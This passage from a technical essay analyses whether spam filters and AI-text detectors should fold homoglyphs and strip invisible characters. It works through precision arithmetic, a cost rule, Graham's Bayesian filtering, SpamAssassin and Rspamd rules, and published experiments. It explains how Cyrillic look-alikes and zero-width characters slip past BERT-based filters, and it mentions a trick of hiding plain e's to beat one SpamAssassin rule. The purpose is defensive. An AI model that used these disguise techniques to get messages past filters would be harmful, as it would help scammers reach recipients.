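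Sanitising can therefore raise or lower the total number of false positives, or leave it unchanged. Measuring this effect requires legitimate messages that contain unusual characters, and a test set of plain English would include very few.

### Precision when spam is rare

A small rise in false positives matters more when most messages are legitimate. Salman and colleagues calculated precision for their adversarially trained BERT, which caught 98.66% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. If π is the share of messages that are spam, precision is:

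π × 0.9866 ÷ (π × 0.9866 + (1 − π) × 0.0082)

Among 10,000 messages of which 5% are spam, the filter catches about 493 of the 500 spam messages and wrongly flags about 78 of the 9,500 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, is about 86%. If a poorly designed sanitiser adds half a percentage point to the false positive rate, the filter wrongly flags about 125 legitimate messages and precision falls to about 80%.

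| Share of messages that are spam | Precision at 0.82% false positives | Precision at 1.32% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 13.4% (UCI collection) | 94.9% | 92.0% |
| 35% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 50% (balanced test set) | 99.2% | 98.7% |

On a balanced test set, the same half point lowers precision by only 0.5 points, which an engineer might easily overlook. The 35% row uses an estimate, quoted by Salman and colleagues, of the share of text messages worldwide that are spam. A phone that receives mostly bank codes and messages from friends may be closer to the first row.

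### When sanitising is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the spam that sanitising helps to catch with the false alarms it adds. In addition to π, it uses four quantities:

- a is the share of spam that uses characters the sanitiser can repair.
- G is the rise in the detection rate for that spam.
- c is the rise in the false positive rate on legitimate messages.
- w is the number of missed spam messages that do as much harm as one false alarm.

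Out of N messages, πN are spam and πaN are disguised spam, so sanitising catches πaGN more of them. It also adds (1 − π)cN false alarms, each with weight w. Dividing both sides by N gives the condition under which sanitising pays:

π·a·G > (1 − π)·c·w

For example, suppose that 5% of messages are spam and that folding raises ordinary BERT's detection of homoglyph spam from 41.3% back to 99.0%, which makes G 57.7 points. Suppose also that c is half a point. Both values are assumptions, because nobody has measured G or c for an SMS filter with a sanitiser.

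If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed spam message, w is 1. In 10,000 messages, 500 of them spam, the sanitiser adds 47.5 false alarms. To offset that harm, about 82 of the spam messages (16.5%) must be disguised, since 82.3 × 0.577 = 47.5. If blocking a bank code is ten times as bad as letting through an advertisement, 823 must be disguised. There are only 500 spam messages, so sanitising would always do more harm than good. On these assumptions, sanitising can offset the harm of its false alarms only if w is no more than about six.

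A larger share of spam makes the rule easier to satisfy:

| Share of messages that are spam | Disguised share needed, w = 1 | Disguised share needed, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5% | Never pays |
| 13.4% | 5.6% | 56.0% |
| 35% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

A stronger classifier makes the rule harder to satisfy because it leaves less for sanitising to recover. For the BERT trained on only two attacks, G is at most 20 points (99.7% minus 79.7%). At 5% spam and a weight of 1, the disguised share would have to reach 47.5% to satisfy the rule.

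#### Estimating the cost before deployment

Half a point may be far too high for a careful sanitiser. If the classifier and its threshold stay the same, a message that sanitising doesn't change keeps its label, so the added false positives can't exceed the share of legitimate messages that the sanitiser changes. If the 47-pair table changed 2.8% of legitimate messages, as it did on RAID, about 18% of those would have to become false positives to add half a point.

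An engineer can measure the share of legitimate messages that sanitising changes by running the sanitiser over old ones, without retraining the classifier. If none of 5,000 randomly chosen messages changes, the true share is probably below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. If c is at that upper limit and 5% of messages are spam, sanitising does more good than harm once 2.0% of spam is disguised, for a weight of 1, or 19.8%, for a weight of 10.

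The rule also leaves out harm to ordinary spam detection. If deleting the pound sign makes the filter miss an extra 1% of undisguised spam, the threshold in the first example rises from 16.5% to 17.9%. An engineer can avoid this small increase by keeping the sign.

#### How much spam is disguised

The two collections described earlier give very different values for a. Lee and colleagues found visually altered characters in 8% of sentences from reported Bitcoin scams. If 8% of spam messages used them, spam made up 5% of all messages, and sanitising regained the full 57.7 points, it could raise the false positive rate by up to 0.24 points before it caused more errors than it prevented. In the phishing collection, only one email in about 385 contained homoglyphs. At that rate, the limit would be one extra false positive in roughly 12,700 legitimate messages.

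Neither collection is a random sample of spam. The share of disguised messages also depends partly on the filter, since a spammer who discovered how easily homoglyphs get past BERT would have good reason to disguise every message. An engineer who waits for disguised spam to become common before adding a sanitiser will let much of it through in the meantime.

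## Whether to delete unusual characters or count them as evidence

A sanitiser turns "frее", spelled with Cyrillic letters, into "free" and keeps no record of the disguise. Some developers of spam filters think this is a mistake because it removes evidence of spam. They argue that honest senders rarely mix scripts inside a word, while spammers do it to get past filters.

### Graham's argument

The argument goes back to the programmer Paul Graham. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that counts how often each word occurs in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail. From these counts it works out the probability p that a message containing the word is spam. It then takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

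p₁p₂…p₁₅ ÷ (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

Graham predicted that spammers who wrote a vulgar word with a zero in it would make their messages easier to catch, because honest people rarely spell it that way. A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gave figures from the working filter. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. The filter assigned a default of 0.4 to any spelling it had never seen.

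| Spelling | Spam probability | Odds of spam, p ÷ (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| V1agra, once the filter has learned it | 0.9998 | 4,999 |
| Viagra | 0.9848 | 65 |
| A new misspelling | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Changing "V1agra" back to "Viagra" weakens the evidence that a message is spam by a factor of 77 if the filter's training data included the disguised spelling, but strengthens it by a factor of about 97 if the spelling is new to the filter.

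The 77 is probably too high for most people, because Graham's legitimate mail was often about spam and so contained the word "Viagra". The 0.9998 is a fixed value that, according to *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), the filter gave to any word that had occurred only in spam and no more than ten times.

For a filter that learns each spelling separately, the value of sanitising depends on how often spammers reuse a spelling. SpamAssassin developers disagreed about this in *Bug 7022*, a discussion of whether to convert messages to ASCII before checking them. John Hardin worried about losing "a fairly strong spam sign". Ivo Truxa replied that most letters have 20 or more accented or similar-looking variants, which gives a five-letter word 20⁵, or 3.2 million, spellings. The filter would have to learn each of them, whereas converting them all to the plain word would make that word stronger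 evidence.

In *Interesting unsure*, a message to the developers of another filter, Popiel (2003) expected spammers to stick with a few misspellings, so that each new one would work "for about a day". The Bitcoin scams that Lee and colleagues collected support this, because their disguises are repetitive. But Popiel also assumed that spammers would find it too expensive or too technical to create fresh spellings for every message, and a short program can now do this.

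A filter can avoid the problem by counting every word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters as the same feature, however the spammer spelled it. This works on the first message that uses a new spelling. It also avoids an error Graham ran into when his filter blocked an honest email from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The filter had treated each word in capitals as separate evidence, and Graham concluded that it should have counted the capitals as a single feature.

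### Do honest senders really avoid unusual characters?

Spammers certainly use unusual characters, but it is harder to establish that honest people don't. A blog post from the security company LevelBlue, *stupid spammer tricks multi character set text*, shows spam refinancing offers spelled partly with Cyrillic and Cherokee letters.

Bilingual writers mostly switch scripts between words, and the open-source spam filter Rspamd allows for this. According to its *Chartable module* documentation, Rspamd counts changes of script within a word and adds nothing for a Latin word beside a Cyrillic one. Multilingual and Slavic mail can still cause false positives, according to the same documentation. Russian speakers sometimes add a Russian ending to a Latin abbreviation, as in "SMSка" for a text message. Rspamd's default threshold, equivalent to mixed scripts in about 30% of words, protects such writers,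 but a spammer who disguises two words in twenty would probably stay below it.

Cruder rules do more harm. One SpamAssassin rule adds points when too many of a message's e's are not the ordinary letter. *I sending emails using PHPMailer and SpamAssassin is tagging it* (2019), a question-and-answer thread, describes a legitimate email that received 3.3 points from this rule. Two other senders also triggered it, one writing in a language full of é and ě and the other sending a Russian email that contained links in Latin letters. One person got past the rule by hiding a row of ordinary e's in the message, which a spammer could also do.

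Accented letters belong to the Latin script, so a rule that flags them doesn't test for mixed scripts. The chat server in UnrealIRCd's *antimixedutf8 sureact* similarly punished ordinary users because Unicode keeps accented letters in a different block, or range of code points, from plain ones. Some administrators block a language on purpose. Günther (2026), in *Block emails with Chinese and Cyrillic characters in the subject*, extended a rule to cover more accented letters because Polish and Czech emails were still getting through. That may suit a server whose users expect no Polish mail, but it has little to do with detecting disguises.

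Decorative letters are a harder case because legitimate businesses use them too. The fashion brands in *Data interference* used them in their Instagram posts, and a shop's newsletter might do the same. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 7844*, somebody reported a subject line that spelled "Viagra" in mathematical letters. One contributor suspected that any such letter in a subject line should add to the spam score by itself, and another joked that only maths professors had a reason to use them. Unicode doesn't assign mathematical letters to a particular script, so a rule that only compares scripts could miss them. Zero-width characters are even weaker evidence, since people can pick them up by copying text from a web page.

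SpamAssassin's *Bug 6389* gives figures for one rule based on non-ASCII text, which matched 1.13% of spam and 0.033% of legitimate mail. A match was therefore about 35 times as common in spam. But if only 5% of messages are spam, 10,000 messages would contain about 5.6 spam matches and 3.1 legitimate ones, so more than a third of the matches would be legitimate mail. One of the false positives was a French email from an ordinary mail program.

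A word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters is a strong enough sign of spam to raise a message's spam score, but it shouldn't block the message by itself. Its weight should also differ between users. Graham recommended calculating probabilities from each person's own mail, so a mixed word would count for less for somebody whose friends write "SMSка".

### Why the argument is weaker for sentiment

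Spammers use unusual characters to hide words from filters, so those characters are evidence that a message is spam. But a reviewer who pastes in a zero-width space is about as likely to have liked the film as hated it. If the character is equally common in positive and negative reviews, deleting it removes no information about sentiment.

Sanitising can prevent a sentiment model from learning a false connection between unusual characters and sentiment. If many negative reviews in the training data came from one website that inserted zero-width spaces, the model might treat those characters as a sign of a negative review and misclassify a positive review from the same site.

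Emoji often express the opinion itself, so a sentiment model needs the specific emoji as input. A count of unusual characters would be the same for 😀 and 😡. Disguised swear words may also be evidence of sentiment, since an angry reviewer might swap in an odd letter to get past a site's obscenity filter. Fake reviews are closer to spam, but a separate fraud detector can flag them without changing the sentiment label.

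### What a model learns from disguised email

One way to keep the evidence is to leave disguised text in the training data and let the model learn from it. Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020), in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, seem to show that this works extremely well. They used 1,500 spam and 3,672 legitimate emails from the Enron collection, training a decision tree, a random forest, naive Bayes and an SVM on 80% of them and testing on the rest. Each classifier received only a list of the words present in an email.

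The disguise replaced the letters a, e, k, o, p, c and y with Cyrillic look-alikes. There were three experiments:

| Letters replaced in | Result |
|---|---|
| No emails | All scores close to 100% |
| Test emails only | Accuracy, recall and F1 fell by about half, precision by about 20% |
| Training and test emails | All scores close to 100% |

In the middle experiment, the classifiers flagged most of the legitimate emails as spam. A spammer wants the opposite error, so the result is poor evidence that the trick gets spam delivered. The SMS filters tested by Salman and colleagues, by contrast, let disguised messages through. A model that recognises almost no words has to fall back on a default prediction, and the Enron classifiers may have learned that an email without the company's usual vocabulary was probably spam.

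Sokolov and colleagues also sent plain and disguised versions of a scam message through a Microsoft business email account. The filter flagged the plain version but delivered the disguised one to the inbox. This is the relevant kind of error, but they tested only one message.

The models in the last experiment must have reached their near-perfect scores by learning the words of the messages in their altered spelling. They couldn't have learned to treat odd characters as a sign of spam, because Sokolov and colleagues replaced the letters in legitimate emails too.

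The last experiment almost repeats the first. Each Latin letter always became the same Cyrillic letter, so "free" turned into the same new word everywhere it occurred, and no two words merged. The classifiers received the same table of present and absent words with different column names. A filter trained this way should therefore do as badly on ordinary email as the ordinary filter did on disguised email. It would also fail if a spammer replaced only some of the e's.

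Testing whether a model uses disguised characters as evidence of spam requires disguising some of the spam in its training data, then testing it on legitimate messages that contain the same characters. Salman and colleagues trained BERT on disguised spam, and it detected 99.5% of homoglyph spam. This may be partly because it learned to treat any Cyrillic letter as a sign of spam. They don't report a test on legitimate messages with Cyrillic letters, so their results can't show whether it did.

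### Sanitising in training and in use

An engineer can sanitise the training data, the messages that arrive later, or both. Mady and colleagues tested every combination with their detector of AI-written text. They trained the detector on about 1.55 million texts and tested it on 672,000 documents from RAID, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human text. The table gives the share of machine-written documents that each version detected.

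| Training text | Text in use | All test documents | Unattacked documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised | Sanitised | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Sanitised | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Sanitised | 96.57% | 96.98% |

The detector trained on sanitised text and then given raw text did worst by a wide margin. The rates given earlier, 11.05% for homoglyphs and 1.12% for zero-width spaces, come from this detector, whose training data contained neither. Training on raw text alone raised them to 85.78% and 73.80%.

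Mady and colleagues conclude that sanitising the training data does harm because it turns useful attacked examples into duplicates of clean ones, which they then discarded. But this explanation doesn't fit the comparison between the first and last rows very well. If the detector sanitises everything it receives, the homoglyphs in its table never reach the model, so training on them shouldn't matter much. The detector trained on raw text was 2.05 points better overall and 1.54 points better on unattacked documents. Most of the advantage must therefore have another cause, perhaps its larger training set.

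Raw training's advantage could also be luck. The comparison used one training run per version, and scores on this measure varied by 10.68 points across three runs of one version that differed only in their random starting points. Raw training also scored higher in a second set of comparisons with extra hand-made features, 94.72% to 87.45%, which makes luck less likely. An engineer could test the earlier explanation by sanitising the training texts and keeping the duplicates.

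On three other collections without character attacks, the four versions' average accuracies differed by at most 0.41 points, so the choice of where to sanitise barely affected accuracy on ordinary English. This result can't be assumed to hold for Persian or Vietnamese, because all the text was English and the sanitiser strips accents and deletes every format character.

For a spam filter, sanitising messages at classification time is the safer part of this advice. Raw training examples are easy to keep, and they give the model some training on look-alike characters that the folding table lacks.

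### Giving the model the difference

A classifier can also receive a measure of how much sanitising changed the text. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, built a detector of AI-written text that works in three steps:

1. It sanitises a copy of the text.
2. It calculates several measures of the difference between the copy and the original.
3. It gives the classifier the original text together with those measures.

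Sanitising changes "frее prize", which contains two Cyrillic letters, to "free prize". The Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits between the two versions, is 2. The Jaccard index, the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both, is 1 ÷ 3. The word error rate is 1 ÷ 2 because one of the two words changed. The detector also compares the meanings of the two versions, using vectors from a language model.

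The next table compares this detector with one that had only adversarial training. Both used ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model. The figures are the share of attacked AI-written text each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Inserted letters | 70.5% | 95.5% |
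| Paraphrasing | 51.2% | 85.4% |

The gain on homoglyphs is large, but the training examples may have made it too easy to achieve. Teja and colleagues describe attacking only AI-written texts to make these examples, so a model could learn to treat any text that changes a lot under sanitising as AI-written. Elsewhere they say they attacked the entire collection to test robustness, which leaves it unclear whether the test included altered human texts. A spam filter's developer would most need the false positive rate on altered human texts, because honest messages with unusual characters are the ones at risk.

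The paraphrasing result is also odd. As with synonyms, no sanitiser can recover the original wording, so the difference measures should contain little information about this attack. Some other feature of the paraphrased texts, such as their punctuation, may have made them detectable.

### Four designs compared

Suppose a blunt sanitiser folds look-alikes and deletes all emoji and format characters. The table follows three messages through four possible designs.

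| Design | Spam offering a "frее prize" | Persian message with non-joiners | Review whose emoji carry the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitise in training and in use | Classifier reads "free prize" | Words are damaged, but in the same way as in training | Opinion lost, though the model has learned to use other clues |
| Sanitise only in use | Classifier reads "free prize", and has some practice with unlisted look-alikes | Damaged words are unfamiliar to the model | Opinion lost, along with clues the model relies on |
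| Classify both versions | Sanitised version exposes the offer, and raw version may expose the disguise | Raw version is intact, but the damaged copy may cause a false alarm | Raw version keeps the opinion, but the two labels may conflict |
| Sanitise and pass on a count of changes | Classifier reads "free prize" and learns that two letters changed | Words are damaged, and correct spelling raises the count | Opinion lost, and the count doesn't say which emoji were there |

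A narrower sanitiser that keeps emoji and the zero-width non-joiners used in Persian avoids most of the damage in all four designs. The count of unusual characters should also be narrow, for example covering only words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, so that a Persian writer's spelling doesn't add to it.

Passing on a count can also preserve most of the protection that sanitising gives. Let g be the spam score of the sanitised text s(x), let c(x) be the number of disguised words, and let w be a weight of zero or more:

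score(x) = g(s(x)) + w·c(x)

If a spammer disguises x as x′ and the sanitiser fully undoes the disguise, s(x′) equals s(x). The count of unusual characters cannot fall, so the disguised message never scores lower than the plain one. Teja and colleagues' design doesn't guarantee this, because its classifier still receives the raw text.

Classifying both versions gives a similar guarantee if the filter uses the higher of the two spam scores. This requires extra computation and causes more false alarms, as with the "any" rule for voting. Taking the higher score makes no sense for sentiment, where neither label is the dangerous one. A sentiment system would need another rule, such as using the raw version unless it contains mixed-script words.

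SpamAssassin users can already run a version of this design. Oyer (2023), in *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::ASCII*, describes an add-on that makes an ASCII copy of each message. New rules check the copy, and the existing rules still check the original. A separate rule raises the spam score when names on a list, such as Microsoft or DocuSign, contain non-ASCII letters. The list is sensible because an honest sender has little reason to write "Micrоsoft" with a Cyrillic о. In the discussion of *Bug 7022*, Oyer reported that the add-on reduced missed spam by a modest 4% on a small collection of real email, with no change in false positives.

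Graham had suggested something similar in 2003. When the filter had no probability for "FREE!!!", it looked up simpler forms such as "free!" and "free" and used the one whose probability was furthest from 0.5. For disguised words, this method would give "V1agra" its own probability of 0.9998 if the filter knew that spelling and the 0.9848 of "Viagra" if it did not, so the default of 0.4 would never apply. Graham also noted that finding a hidden word by reassembling its pieces would be evidence of spam.

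### Judging a copy and delivering the original

In all four designs, the recipient normally gets the original message, while the filter bases at least part of its decision on a copy. This is dangerous when the message contains links. Suppose a scammer registers an address that looks like "paypal.com" but has a Cyrillic а. Folding turns it into the real address, so a filter that looks up the links in its sanitised copy finds a trusted company, while a recipient who clicks the original link reaches the scammer's site. A filter should therefore take links from the original message. It can still compare them with their folded forms, because an address that matches a well-known one only after folding is strong evidence of fraud.

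A faulty cleaned copy of a message can also harm honest senders without anybody noticing, since the message looks normal on the screen. The word-counting part of SpamAssassin stores simplified forms of each word beside the original, so "Foo!" also produces "Foo", "foo!" and "foo". According to SpamAssassin's *Bug 7314*, the clean-up step recognised only Latin letters, so it deleted almost every Cyrillic letter and left empty tokens. Many different Russian words could then become the same token, and if a filter's training data contained more Russian spam than honest Russian mail, that token would count against any Russian message.

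Even a converter that works as intended can misspell words. *Text ASCII Convert*, the software behind Oyer's add-on, matches characters by appearance and turns the German ß into a capital B, so "Straße" ("street") becomes "StraBe". Delivering the sanitised text would ensure that recipients read the same text that was classified, but it would also pass on these errors. Storing both versions of a blocked message is better, because an engineer investigating a complaint can then check whether the sender's words or the sanitiser's changes triggered the filter.
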